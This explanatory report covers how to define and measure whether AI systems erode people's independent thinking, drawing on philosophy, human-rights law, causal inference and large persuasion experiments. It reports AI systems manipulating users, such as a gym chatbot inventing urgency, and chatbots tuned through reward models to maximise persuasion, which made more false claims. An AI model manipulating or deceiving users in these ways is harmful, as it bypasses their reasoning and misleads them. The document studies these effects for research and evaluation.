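# Measuring whether AI systems undermine independent human thinking

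## What the question asks and the basics of measuring influence

Sovereignty of thought is a person's ability to form beliefs, judgments and decisions through their own reasoning. Many people now read, write and make decisions with the help of AI systems such as ChatGPT. This raises the practical question of whether we can measure if such a system leaves its users thinking for themselves. Whether an AI system has a mind of its own, or should act independently, is a separate question.

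"Independent human thinking" is not an established scientific term. The closest term is "cognitive sovereignty", which writers define in different ways. *The Memory Wars* (Brcic, 2025) introduced it for the ability of individuals, groups and nations to maintain autonomous thought and preserve their identity, and focused on AI assistants that remember their users. A few months later, *Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap* (2026) defined it as the capacity of a state or a person to protect neural processes from unauthorised outside modulation, which mostly means securing brain–computer interfaces and the cloud platforms behind them. Product Impact Podcast's *Cognitive Sovereignty* instead credits the term to Helen Edwards of the Artificiality Institute, and comes closest to the meaning used here, which is staying the author of your own thinking when using AI. Campaigners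 refer to the "sovereignty of the human mind" in an open letter, *AI: Let Us Rise to Protect the Sovereignty of the Human Mind*. Human-rights bodies prefer "freedom of thought", the subject of *Think Again* (2026), a policy brief from ODIHR, the human-rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

A claim that a product protects or erodes sovereignty of thought means little unless the person making it says what they measured. Definitions matter because epistemic autonomy, the philosophers' term for governing one's own beliefs well, may include relying on others for good reason.

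### Three effects that people run together

In the broad sense, influence is any change, good or bad, that an AI system causes in a person's beliefs, values, reasoning or actions. Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating all kinds of influence as the same.

Suppose a woman plans to repair her twelve-year-old car. She asks a chatbot, which compares the likely repair bills with the price of a used replacement. She checks two of the figures, finds them about right, and sells the car. The chatbot changed her mind, but she reached the decision through her own reasoning.

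A man is hesitating over a gym membership when the chatbot on the gym's website tells him that eleven of his neighbours have joined today and that the price goes up at midnight. Both claims are false, and he signs. This is manipulation, which is persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning instead of engaging it.

In a final example, a student has let an assistant outline every essay for a year. When he has to answer an exam question on paper, he can't get started, or perhaps he could but no longer sees why he should bother. The outlines were honest and sound, and he may hold exactly the opinions he would have held without them, but he has lost the ability or the will to reason alone.

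One of these effects can occur without another. The car owner's plans changed completely without any loss of independence, while the student lost some independence without changing her opinion. A manipulative sales pitch can also fail to change the customer's beliefs. Measuring one effect therefore provides poor evidence about the others, and it is easy to find careful work that mixes them together. The best-known survey of the evidence is Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which independent researchers wrote with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its table of "model manipulation capabilities" includes an experiment in which short conversations with an AI system lowered 2,190 people's belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points on average, an effect that persisted two months later. A note in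 the same table calls this "arguably beneficial persuasion". In the ordinary sense of the words, both labels can't be right. Which one is right depends on how the conversations influenced people, which the 16.5-point drop doesn't measure. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

### Why the question has become pressing

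One reason is scale. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts the number of weekly users of conversational AI at over a billion. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone, although its own study acknowledges that one person with several accounts or devices can count more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. Even with one billion users, an effect on one person in a thousand touches a million people, and an experiment with a few hundred participants would almost certainly miss it.

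The other reason is that human autonomy is now officially listed as an AI risk. Bengio and colleagues give it a separate section among the "systemic" risks, alongside the labour market. They describe autonomy as self-rule, meaning that people choose goals that fit their own values and manage to act on them. Its two sides are authenticity and agency. Authenticity means having values and motives that are one's own rather than products of manipulation or deception. Agency means having the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices. Both depend on competence, which covers understanding, planning and self-regulation.

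This scheme fits the everyday examples fairly well. The gym's chatbot undermined authenticity and the student lost competence, while the car owner kept both. Agency involves more than thought, because a person can reason well and still lack the freedom to act on their conclusions.

The same section describes how little anyone has measured. Researchers have no consensus definition of autonomy for people working with AI, and those outside AI companies have limited access to real conversations. Few studies follow people for long, so it is hard to tell a short-term adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change. For example, it is easy to see that someone has stopped doing long division after buying a calculator, but it takes longer to find out whether they have lost anything. The United Nations panel reached much the same view in July 2026, describing the evidence on autonomy as "still emerging"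 and made of snapshots that miss "the cumulative trajectory".

### The missing counterfactual

To know how an AI system affected someone's thinking, one would have to compare what the person thinks now with what they would have thought without the AI, which nobody can observe. Longer studies and better data would help, but they would not remove this obstacle.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave this difficulty the name it still carries, the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Write $Y_t(u)$ for the response of a person $u$ after a treatment $t$, and $Y_c(u)$ for the response of the same person under some other condition $c$. The effect of the treatment on that person is

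$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

and only one of the two terms ever comes into existence. Holland's example is a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and then sits a test. The child's score under the standard programme is not hidden somewhere, waiting for a better instrument. It never happened.

Sometimes people get around this problem by assumption. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on concludes that the switch did it, because they assume the lamp would otherwise have stayed off. Holland calls this the scientific solution, and it works better for lamps than for opinions. A researcher who asks people for their view, lets them talk to a chatbot and asks again must assume that their view would have stayed the same without the chatbot. But it might have changed after an hour's reflection, or just because they answered the same question twice. The researcher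 also can't reset people and run the other condition, because they have already heard the chatbot's arguments.

The alternative is to ask about the average rather than the individual. Suppose four people rate their support for a new tax from 0 to 100, and that we could see both versions of each person, which is impossible in reality. The numbers are invented.

| Person | After talking to the AI | Without the AI | Effect |
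|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 50 | +20 |
| Ben | 35 | 55 | −20 |
| Chloe | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Dev | 65 | 45 | +20 |
| Average | 57.5 | 52.5 | +5 |

In a real experiment, the researcher sees only one score per person. If Ana and Dev are randomly assigned to use the AI and Ben and Chloe to work without it, the researcher compares averages of 67.5 and 57.5 and reports an effect of +10. If Ana and Ben are assigned the AI instead, the two averages are equal and the effect appears to be zero. There are six ways to choose which two people use the AI, and they give estimates of −5, 0, 0, +10, +10 and +15. Any one estimate may be far off, but their average is 5, the true effect.

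Random assignment doesn't bias the result in either direction, and chance differences between the groups tend to shrink as the groups grow. A coin toss has no connection with how curious, busy or gullible a person is, so large groups formed by coin toss should be alike in all those respects, including the ones nobody thought to measure. Groups that people choose for themselves may differ in these respects. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a self-assessment of critical thinking. AI use may have dulled their thinking, or people who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more often. A correlation of this kind can't distinguish between these explanations.

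The average effect of +5 hides what happened to Ben, whom the AI moved 20 points against the tax, the opposite of what it did to Ana and Dev. A system that pushed half its users 20 points one way and half 20 points the other would have an average effect of zero while interfering with everybody. Researchers can detect some of these effects by comparing averages within subgroups, such as people who began in favour and people who began against, or by checking whether answers are more spread out in one group. But these are still measurements of groups, and sovereignty of thought belongs to individuals, so researchers cannot use this kind of experiment to determine whether a particular user's opinion of the tax is her own.

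### Reading the numbers

Holland pointed out that an effect is always relative to another condition, so the measured influence of an AI system can depend heavily on what the control group, the people who do not get the AI, does instead. They might talk to a human, read an article or sit quietly. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues summarise, people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions moved by 17 percentage points after they talked with an AI system and by 9 after they talked with another person. Someone worried about chatbots as such might quote the 17, but the difference of 8 points is the right figure for what AI adds to ordinary human persuasion. In a study of political propaganda, AI-written text shifted readers by 21.2 points, slightly less than the 23 points for real covert propaganda.

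An effect size is the size of such a difference between groups, and researchers report it in several units. An invented example can illustrate most of them. A hundred people discuss a news item with a chatbot, and 30 end up believing a false claim in it. In a control group of a hundred who only read the item, 20 believe the claim.

The gap is 10 **percentage points** (30 minus 20). It is also a 50 percent increase, since 10 is half of 20. Both statements are correct, so a writer can choose whichever sounds more alarming or more reassuring. Bengio and colleagues mention clinicians whose ability to detect tumours without AI had "dropped by 6%" three months after AI support arrived. The figure is ambiguous. If the starting rate were 30 percent, it would have fallen to 24 percent if "6%" means percentage points, or to a little over 28 percent if it means a proportion of the starting rate.

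When the outcome is a rating, the average shift doesn't show how many people changed their views or by how much. An average shift of 10 points on a 100-point agreement scale could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in ten went from total disagreement to total agreement while the rest did not change. These two results have very different implications for independent thinking.

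The **odds ratio** divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another. In the chatbot group, 30 people believed the claim and 70 did not, so the odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. In the control group they are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The odds ratio is therefore about 1.7, where 1 would mean no difference. Statisticians like this measure because it suits their models for yes-or-no outcomes, but readers tend to misread it as "1.7 times as likely", when 30 percent is 1.5 times 20 percent. An odds ratio is also hard to interpret without the starting percentage, because a rise from 84 to 90 percent and a rise from 1 to 1.7 percent both give about 1.7.

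For scores on a test or scale, researchers often use the **standard deviation**, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average. Four people who score 50, 50, 70 and 70 have an average of 60, and each sits 10 points from it, so the standard deviation is 10. (When the distances differ, the standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance.) When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. Suppose a control group averages 60 on a reasoning test with a standard deviation of 10, and people who have spent a term working with an AI system average 57 when they take the test without it. The effect is −0.3 standard deviations, which places the average member of the AI group around the 38th percentile of the control group.

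This unit allows comparison between tests with different scales, but the result depends on who took the test. Among students of very similar ability, whose scores had a standard deviation of 5, the same three-point drop would be −0.6.

These figures are of little use without an estimate of how far chance could have moved them, as the four-person example shows. Researchers usually report a 95 percent **confidence interval**, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 experiments. For the false news claim, the interval for the difference between 30 of 100 and 20 of 100 runs from roughly −2 to +22 percentage points. With a thousand people in each group and the same percentages, it narrows to between 6 and 14 points.

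The wide interval includes zero, so a researcher might report "no statistically significant effect", which many readers and some press offices will treat as "no effect". But the data are as consistent with an increase of 20 points as with no increase. To show that an AI system does not affect people's thinking, researchers need a narrow interval close to zero, which requires a study large enough to detect harm if there were any.

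## Definitions of independent thinking that can be tested

Before studying whether AI systems harm independent thinking, researchers have to decide what would count as harm. There are at least six definitions of independent thinking, and they differ on whether it is something people do, something they are able to do, or something other people must respect. A loss is much easier to observe under some definitions than others.

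### Authorship

Konigsberg's philosophy paper *Cognitive Sovereignty: The Authorship Problem in AI-Assisted Thought* offers the definition closest to the everyday idea of "thinking for yourself". Konigsberg defines cognitive sovereignty as the capacity to remain the genuine author of the process that leads to one's beliefs and judgments, and divides it into three abilities. "Displacement detection" means noticing when a tool is building one's reasoning rather than supplying material to reason with. "Process connection" means staying aware of how a judgment came about, including the evidence, the doubts and the effort. "Authorship discrimination" means distinguishing a conclusion one reached oneself from a conclusion one read and approved.

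In one of Konigsberg's examples, a policy analyst has an AI system draft a position paper, finds its logic and evidence sound, and approves it. She would pass a test of critical thinking. But if she could not have built the argument herself, or can't say which parts are hers, she has lost some sovereignty in Konigsberg's sense. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) calls a similar condition "epistemia", the feeling of knowing without the labour of judgment. The paper links this condition to the move from search engines, which left readers to compare documents, to chatbots that give one fluent answer.

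Konigsberg acknowledges that no instrument for measuring cognitive sovereignty exists yet. To observe a loss of it, a researcher could log whether an analyst or an AI contributed each argument to a position paper, wait a week, and ask the analyst which arguments were hers. Questionnaires won't be enough, because the people who have lost the most may be the least able to notice.

Konigsberg offers indirect evidence in the meantime. Fernandes and colleagues ran two studies, with 246 and 452 participants, in which people used ChatGPT to solve problems from the US law school admission test. Participants scored three points above a comparison population but overestimated their performance by four points. Konigsberg interprets this as a failure to tell their own work from the machine's. A simpler explanation is that they may have known ChatGPT did the work but thought it did better than it had.

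### Autonomy in degrees

In *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026) propose four typical features of autonomy, each a matter of degree: figuring things out oneself, trusting others with good reason, forming beliefs without bypassing one's own competence, and believing conscientiously. They start from Kant's call to use one's own reason and ask whether people should want to do so all the time. They reject epistemic egoism, roughly the view that one's own faculties deserve a trust that other people's do not, and offer the four features in its place.

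They illustrate this with the writing assistant Grammarly. A nine-year-old has minimal autonomy when using it, but a professional editor's autonomy remains high because she can judge its suggestions. If that is right, an AI product can't be given a single autonomy score, and a study that doesn't measure what its participants could already do will be hard to interpret.

Under this definition, a loss of autonomy is a drop in any of the four features, and each needs its own observation. To find out whether a belief bypassed someone's competence, for example, a researcher might replace a good argument with a bad one and see whether the person notices. Combining the results is harder. If a student works out less for herself than a year ago but has become much better at choosing whom to trust, her autonomy may have risen or fallen, depending on how the features are weighted. Anyone who reports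 a single score has chosen those weights and should publish them. Bracker and van Woudenberg also describe "autonomy self-deception", in which people keep an illusion of competence while becoming dependent, so self-ratings are a poor guide here too.

### Governing one's mind through others

Bracker and van Woudenberg allow for trusting others. Carter and Levy go further in *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others* (October 2026) and argue that any epistemic autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people, tools and technology.

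Cardiff University's *Socializing Intellectual Autonomy* (2020) distinguishes self-governance, which means regulating one's own thinking, from self-reliance, which means doing without the intellectual efforts of others. Carter and Levy keep self-governance but give up self-reliance as an ideal. Carter (2017), in *Intellectual autonomy, epistemic dependence and cognitive enhancement*, held that a virtuously autonomous thinker does not form beliefs in isolation. Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, wanted to replace the term "intellectual autonomy" with "intellectual interdependence", arguing that good thinkers think with others and respond intelligently to what others tell them.

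Some kinds of dependence may still be harmful. In a review of Carter's earlier book, *Autonomous Knowledge*, Tweedt explains Carter's argument that knowledge must come about through the person who has it and not through the compulsion of an external device.

On this view, a loss of independence is a failure of self-government, such as trust that no longer responds to how good the source is. Heavy use of a chatbot is not evidence of such a failure. An experimenter could test whether trust still responds to quality by making a chatbot less accurate halfway through a study and measuring whether people rely on it less. Telling support from control is a subtler problem. *Epistemic Autonomy*, the University of Oxford page for Carter and Levy's joint research project, lists among its questions when "scaffolding" for someone's thinking stops supporting their agency and becomes paternalistic. A chatbot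 that steers its users towards better sources could be either supportive or paternalistic, and a measure of how well they choose their sources would not show which.

### Situational disempowerment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) needed a definition they could apply to 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not true to their own values, and their actions are misaligned with those values. A conversation is disempowering if it moves the user in any of these directions.

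Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might give this person the false belief that the forest is only degraded scrubland. Or the person might know the facts but, under pressure they don't notice, come to put economic needs above the environment when that isn't what they value. Or they might see the facts clearly and value the forest, but the public comment they ask the assistant to draft might not reflect their position. Sharma and colleagues count this last case as disempowerment even though the person could have written a faithful comment, because their definition concerns outcomes rather than capacities.

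To apply the definition fully, a researcher has to know both the truth about the world and the person's real values. Researchers can rarely learn those values from transcripts, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measure disempowerment *potential*, the features of a conversation that could lead to these outcomes. They compare it to a doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes the patient's understanding of their own health, which creates a potential for disempowerment even if the doctor never abuses it. Occasionally a user returns to the chat and says "it wasn't me" about a message the assistant wrote, which is evidence of actual disempowerment, but people who regret a decision have no particular reason to tell the chatbot.

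Someone can also think independently and still count as disempowered under this definition. An ancient astronomer who concluded after years of careful observation that the sun circles the earth was disempowered to the extent that this belief was inaccurate, although hardly anyone was thinking more independently. A person can also pick up true beliefs without thinking at all.

Researchers who measure inauthentic values also have to settle who decides whether a value is inauthentic. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) argue in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* that institutions routinely override what people in close relationships with chatbots say about their own experience, without establishing the grounds for doing so. A researcher likewise owes the user a justification for scoring her value judgment as inauthentic when she insists that it is her own.

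### What a person can still do alone

A more direct approach is to take the AI away and measure what people can do without it. *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, by the think tank CFG, defines "cognitive integrity" as "the capacity to think, decide and act autonomously". *Althea* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, examines whether people gain a more durable ability to verify claims when an assistant supports their reasoning without giving the final verdict.

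A loss is then a drop in unaided performance relative to how the same people would have performed had they never used the AI. Measuring it requires a test without AI after a delay, and a control group. Conversation records can't replace this test. *Althea* cites an analysis of 250,000 conversations with Claude in which the assistant was actively teaching in two-thirds of cases, but this doesn't show whether the users learned anything or simply handed over the work.

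The hard part is choosing which abilities to test. CFG describes research on developers learning a new programming language, in which those who had AI write or debug their code understood the underlying concepts less well than those who asked it for explanations. Whether this weaker understanding matters depends on what else it affects. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who have GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars have lost a skill without being disempowered. In their view, losing a skill disempowers someone only if the skill is integral to seeing the world accurately, sensing what matters to them, or acting on their values.

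That filter is sensible, but people will disagree about how to apply it. Most wouldn't miss celestial navigation but would mind losing the ability to follow an argument, and mental arithmetic and drafting a letter of complaint are somewhere in between. A skill can also change. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* discusses pilots, who still know how to fly but now supervise while the autopilot makes routine corrections. It suggests that abilities in such cases are partly reorganised into setting rules and reviewing unusual situations. A test of manual corrections alone could show a decline and miss the pilots' skill at supervising.

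Being able to think independently also differs from doing it. If the student with the ready-made outlines has lost only the will to write alone, he might still do well on a compulsory test.

### Freedom of thought in law

Human-rights law focuses on what others do to the thinker. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought absolutely, so governments may not restrict it even in an emergency. *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021), a report by the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, was the first comprehensive attempt within the United Nations to set out what the right covers. Shaheed found that international law does not define "thought", although the European Court of Human Rights considers that it could include an intention to vote for a particular party.

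Shaheed identifies four possible attributes of the right to freedom of thought. Nobody may force people to reveal their thoughts, punish them for their thoughts or alter their thoughts impermissibly, and states should foster an environment in which people can think freely. Impermissible alteration is the most relevant to AI systems, and it takes three forms. Coercion uses force or threats, modification directly changes the brain's chemistry or function without consent, and manipulation engages a person's psychological processes to control them. Ordinary persuasion is not coercion, and the right does not protect anyone from other people's ideas.

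Shaheed suggests assessing suspected manipulation by asking whether the person consented, whether a reasonable person would have been aware of the influence, whether the influencer exploited an imbalance of power, and whether there was harm. Some commentators think harm is not always necessary, because influence that undermines rational decision-making may violate the right even when it leads people to something good.

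A loss in this sense requires someone to have interfered, so an investigator can begin with the influencer's conduct, such as hidden sponsorship, which is often easier to document than the contents of a mind. But an honest assistant that outlines a student's essays for a year commits no violation. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) distinguishes freedom from mental engagement, since users may freely choose to rely heavily on AI while doing very little reasoning. Courts offer little help with borderline cases. Shaheed found that the UN Human Rights Committee had, with one possible exception, decided complaints of such violations under other rights.

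### When deferring is rational

Under several of these definitions, people seem to score worse for trusting a source that is more reliable than they are, even though doing so is often sensible. Suppose a person answers 70 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, an AI system answers 90 percent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 percent of the questions, with the AI right on 27 percent (0.9 × 0.3) and the person right on 7 percent (0.1 × 0.7). So when they disagree, the AI has about a four in five chance of being right. A person who always keeps their own answer would look independent but get 30 percent of the questions wrong, compared with 10 percent if they always accepted the AI's answer.

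Konigsberg accepts that adopting an AI system's reasoning can be rational if the person is competent to evaluate it, understands the system's limits and deliberately decides to adopt it. These conditions suit the policy analyst better than a patient, who defers to a doctor precisely because she can't evaluate the diagnosis. Carter and Levy's position fits the patient better because it requires competence in choosing a doctor and in noticing when to get another opinion, which she can have without knowing any medicine. A researcher can therefore learn little from how often people accept AI answers without also knowing how good the answers were and what reasons people had for trusting them.

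According to the Oxford project page, deferring about facts seems much less problematic than deferring about values. Believing that a vaccine is safe because an expert said so is very different from deciding on the same basis that the community's welfare should come before the individual's. Sharma and colleagues make a similar distinction in their definition. An accurate fact from an AI system counts as a benefit to the user, but an AI system that substitutes its own value judgments for the user's risks disempowering them, even if its intentions are good.

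The person's purpose also matters. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* separates performance goals, such as producing a good result now, from learning goals, which concern lasting competence. A shopkeeper who lets an AI system calculate her tax has probably lost nothing she wanted, but a trainee accountant who does the same has missed a chance to learn the calculation, even if the result is correct.

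Deference still has a drawback, because the 90 percent in the example has to come from somebody who checked, and a population that always defers will eventually run short of people who check. Bengio and colleagues report a related concern among researchers that weaker decision-making skills could leave people less able to oversee AI systems in critical sectors, though they consider such society-wide effects highly speculative.

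### If the tool is part of the mind

A more radical objection is that there may be no line between the person and the tool. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so the address was among his beliefs before he looked it up. Their parity principle holds that an external process is cognitive if we would call it cognitive had it happened in the head. If a chatbot's reasoning can qualify, it is partly the user's own, and it would make little sense to ask whether the chatbot has displaced the user's thinking.

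Konigsberg, who considers this the strongest philosophical objection to cognitive sovereignty, replies that a notebook stores what its owner believes, whereas a chatbot produces arguments its user may never have formed. *Position* (2026) similarly describes storing memories outside the head as ordinary offloading, but argues that users who treat a chatbot as an oracle transfer epistemic agency to it, because they also let it judge which sources deserve trust. Konigsberg's reply is convincing for an answer that someone is reading for the first time. Unlike that reader, Otto wrote his own entries, and Clark and Chalmers thought his past endorsement of them might matter. The reply is weaker as a general rule, because brains also produce arguments their owners have never considered.

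Konigsberg adds that chatbots are poorly integrated with their users' minds because users can't see how a chatbot reached its output. But people also can't see how most of their own hunches arise.

The most important reply for measurement is that we can test whether a person can still think without the tool, wherever the boundaries of the mind lie. A defender of the extended mind could object that this is like removing part of Otto's memory and then penalising him for forgetting. But Otto's notebook doesn't belong to a company that could rewrite it overnight. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* argues that outside control becomes a much bigger ethical issue once we accept that our devices are part of our minds, since we are then paying a monthly subscription for part of our own mind and finding adverts in it. Bye and Kuhlmann report that OpenAI's retirement of its GPT-4o model in 2026 affected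 an estimated 800,000 users. If those users had been thinking *with* the model in Clark and Chalmers's sense, OpenAI removed part of their minds when it retired the model.

Even researchers who accept the extended mind thesis have a reason to test people without their AI, because the test shows how well those people would cope if the provider changed or withdrew it. These researchers should also measure how well people think with the AI available, as it is on an ordinary day. In law, the thesis tends to widen the protection of thought. Some people whom Shaheed consulted wanted diaries and search histories to count as thought, although he warned that absolute protection for such material would create complications, including for the justice system.

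### One voter, six definitions

Ruth wants her local library to stay open. The night before a council election, she asks a chatbot which of the two candidates voted to close it. The chatbot correctly answers that Hall did. Ruth doesn't check, and in the morning she votes for Hall's opponent.

| Definition | Has Ruth lost independence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Partly | She drew the conclusion herself, but absorbed its key premise with no sense of the evidence behind it. |
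| Autonomy in degrees | To some degree | She worked out little and took little care. Her trust may still be well founded, if she has good reasons for it. |
| Governing one's mind through others | No, if she would stop trusting a source that let her down | Relying on sources is part of governing one's own mind. |
| Situational disempowerment | No | Her belief is true, she cares about the library, and her vote serves it. |
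| Unaided capacity | Unknown | One unchecked answer doesn't show whether she could find a voting record herself. |
| Freedom of thought | No | She asked for the information, and nobody threatened or deceived her. |

Small changes to the story would change some verdicts but not others. Suppose the chatbot had been wrong and Hall's opponent had voted for closure. Ruth would have gone through the same steps for the same reasons, so her authorship and abilities would be unchanged. But she would now be situationally disempowered, because she would have a false belief and would have voted for the candidate who wanted the library shut. Or suppose the answer was true, but the opponent's campaign had secretly paid for the chatbot to give it. Her belief and vote would still match the facts and her values, but a human-rights lawyer would want to know about the concealment. If she had instead asked whom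 to vote for, and the chatbot had weighed the library against a tax cut for her, Sharma and colleagues would see a potential for distorted value judgment, even if she would have weighed them the same way.

The disagreement carries over to experiments. In a hypothetical trial, 100 voters look up the candidates' records with a chatbot and another 100 use the council's website. Afterwards, 90 people in the chatbot group and 70 in the website group know who voted to close the library. When the researchers ask what this belief is based on, 35 people in the chatbot group and 60 in the website group can describe the evidence. A month later, without AI, 60 people in the chatbot group and 62 in the website group find out how the council voted on another issue.

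The chatbot raised accuracy by 20 percentage points and lowered people's grasp of their own evidence by 25. Any effect on their unaided ability was too small for a trial of this size to detect. Without misquoting the data, the chatbot's maker could advertise the gain in accuracy as proof that the chatbot supports independent thinking, and a critic could cite the 25-point drop as proof that the chatbot undermines it. To prevent this, the researchers would have to commit, before recruiting anyone, to the definition they are testing and the result that would count as a loss.

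## Measuring how far AI changes beliefs and actions

None of the six definitions counts a change of mind in itself as a loss of independence. Researchers have still measured changes of mind more thoroughly than most other effects, in experiments with tens of thousands of people. They estimate efficacy, which is how much an AI system changes people's beliefs or actions compared with a control group. Efficacy doesn't show whether the influence was fair, but higher efficacy makes unfair influence more serious.

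### The standard experiment

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can win people over to a charge on driving into the city centre. They recruit 2,000 people and ask each of them to rate their agreement with three statements about the charge from 0 to 100. The average of the three ratings is the person's starting score. (With three statements, one misread sentence matters less.)

A computer then randomly assigns half of the people to a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue for the charge. The other half chat with the same model about houseplants. After about ten minutes everyone rates the same three statements again, and a month later the researchers ask them once more. The results, with invented numbers, might look like this:

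| Average agreement | Before | After | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argues for the charge | 45 | 57 | 51 |
| Chatbot discusses houseplants | 45 | 47 | 47 |
| Difference | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Support for the charge rose by 12 points among people who heard the case for it. It also rose by 2 points among people who talked about houseplants, perhaps because the first set of questions made them think about traffic. The persuasion therefore had an effect of 10 points, the difference between the two groups. After a month, the effect was 4 points, or 40 percent of the original.

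Real groups rarely start with exactly the same average score, so researchers usually adjust the final scores for the starting scores. This also makes the estimate more precise, because much of the variation in final scores comes from differences in starting scores. If the final scores have a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.8 with the starting scores, the adjustment reduces the standard deviation to 15. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between groups shrinks from about ±2.2 points to ±1.3.

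The control group chats about houseplants so that both groups spend ten minutes typing and experience the novelty of the chatbot. If the control group instead read a leaflet in favour of the charge, the comparison would show what conversation adds to a written argument.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments of this kind with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. On average, the persuasive conditions moved opinions by 9.4 points. Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points further than reading a 200-word message it had written, and the difference was 3.6 points with the larger GPT-4.5.

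With so many conditions, the researchers could estimate how much each change to a model adds to its persuasiveness. Bigger models were modestly more persuasive, and each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with another 1.6 points of persuasion. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, could matter more. Two releases of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points, although the researchers assumed they were the same size. That difference is larger than the 3.2 points that the trend for size predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

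Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. One method trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, but this made no detectable difference to its persuasiveness. Another used a "reward model" trained to predict how far each possible reply would shift the listener. The chatbot drafted at least twelve replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points for openly available models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. It raised a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. A developer's safeguards on its largest models therefore don't stop someone else from building a persuasive chatbot cheaply.

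The instructions given to the models also affected how persuasive they were. The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing" (drawing out the other person's views before arguing). Presenting many facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than this plain instruction.

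Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added only 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. The tailoring used the participant's starting opinion, their reasons for it and, in the later experiments, details such as age, education and party. The result may not apply to an assistant with a year of someone's private conversations, which would have far more information to use.

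The successful methods shared a high information density, measured as the number of checkable claims per conversation. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Information density explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness that the researchers' changes produced. This doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, because the researchers randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims. A model told to use evidence may also sound more confident or write more.

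### The cost in accuracy

To check whether the models' factual claims were true, Hackenburg and colleagues used one language model to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations and another, with web search, to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 percent of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

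| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 release of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

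In the 500 conversations the researchers expected to be most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who were initially opposed. Nearly 30 percent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

One explanation is that a model under pressure to produce more claims runs out of good ones. This is likelier than the explanation that falsehoods persuade better than facts. When the researchers told a model to make information up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive than the same model with ordinary instructions to use evidence.

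The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy does not always hold. Among the open models that had received identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. But a company that tests only how persuasive its model is could easily mistake a gain that came from more false claims for an improvement in the model's arguments, so an evaluator should report accuracy alongside any shift in belief.

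### AI against practised human persuaders

An effect of 10 points is hard to judge without knowing how large an effect a good human persuader could have. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI systems with that of four groups of people. The "random laypeople" came from an online survey panel. The "selected laypeople" had advanced through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The 19 professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

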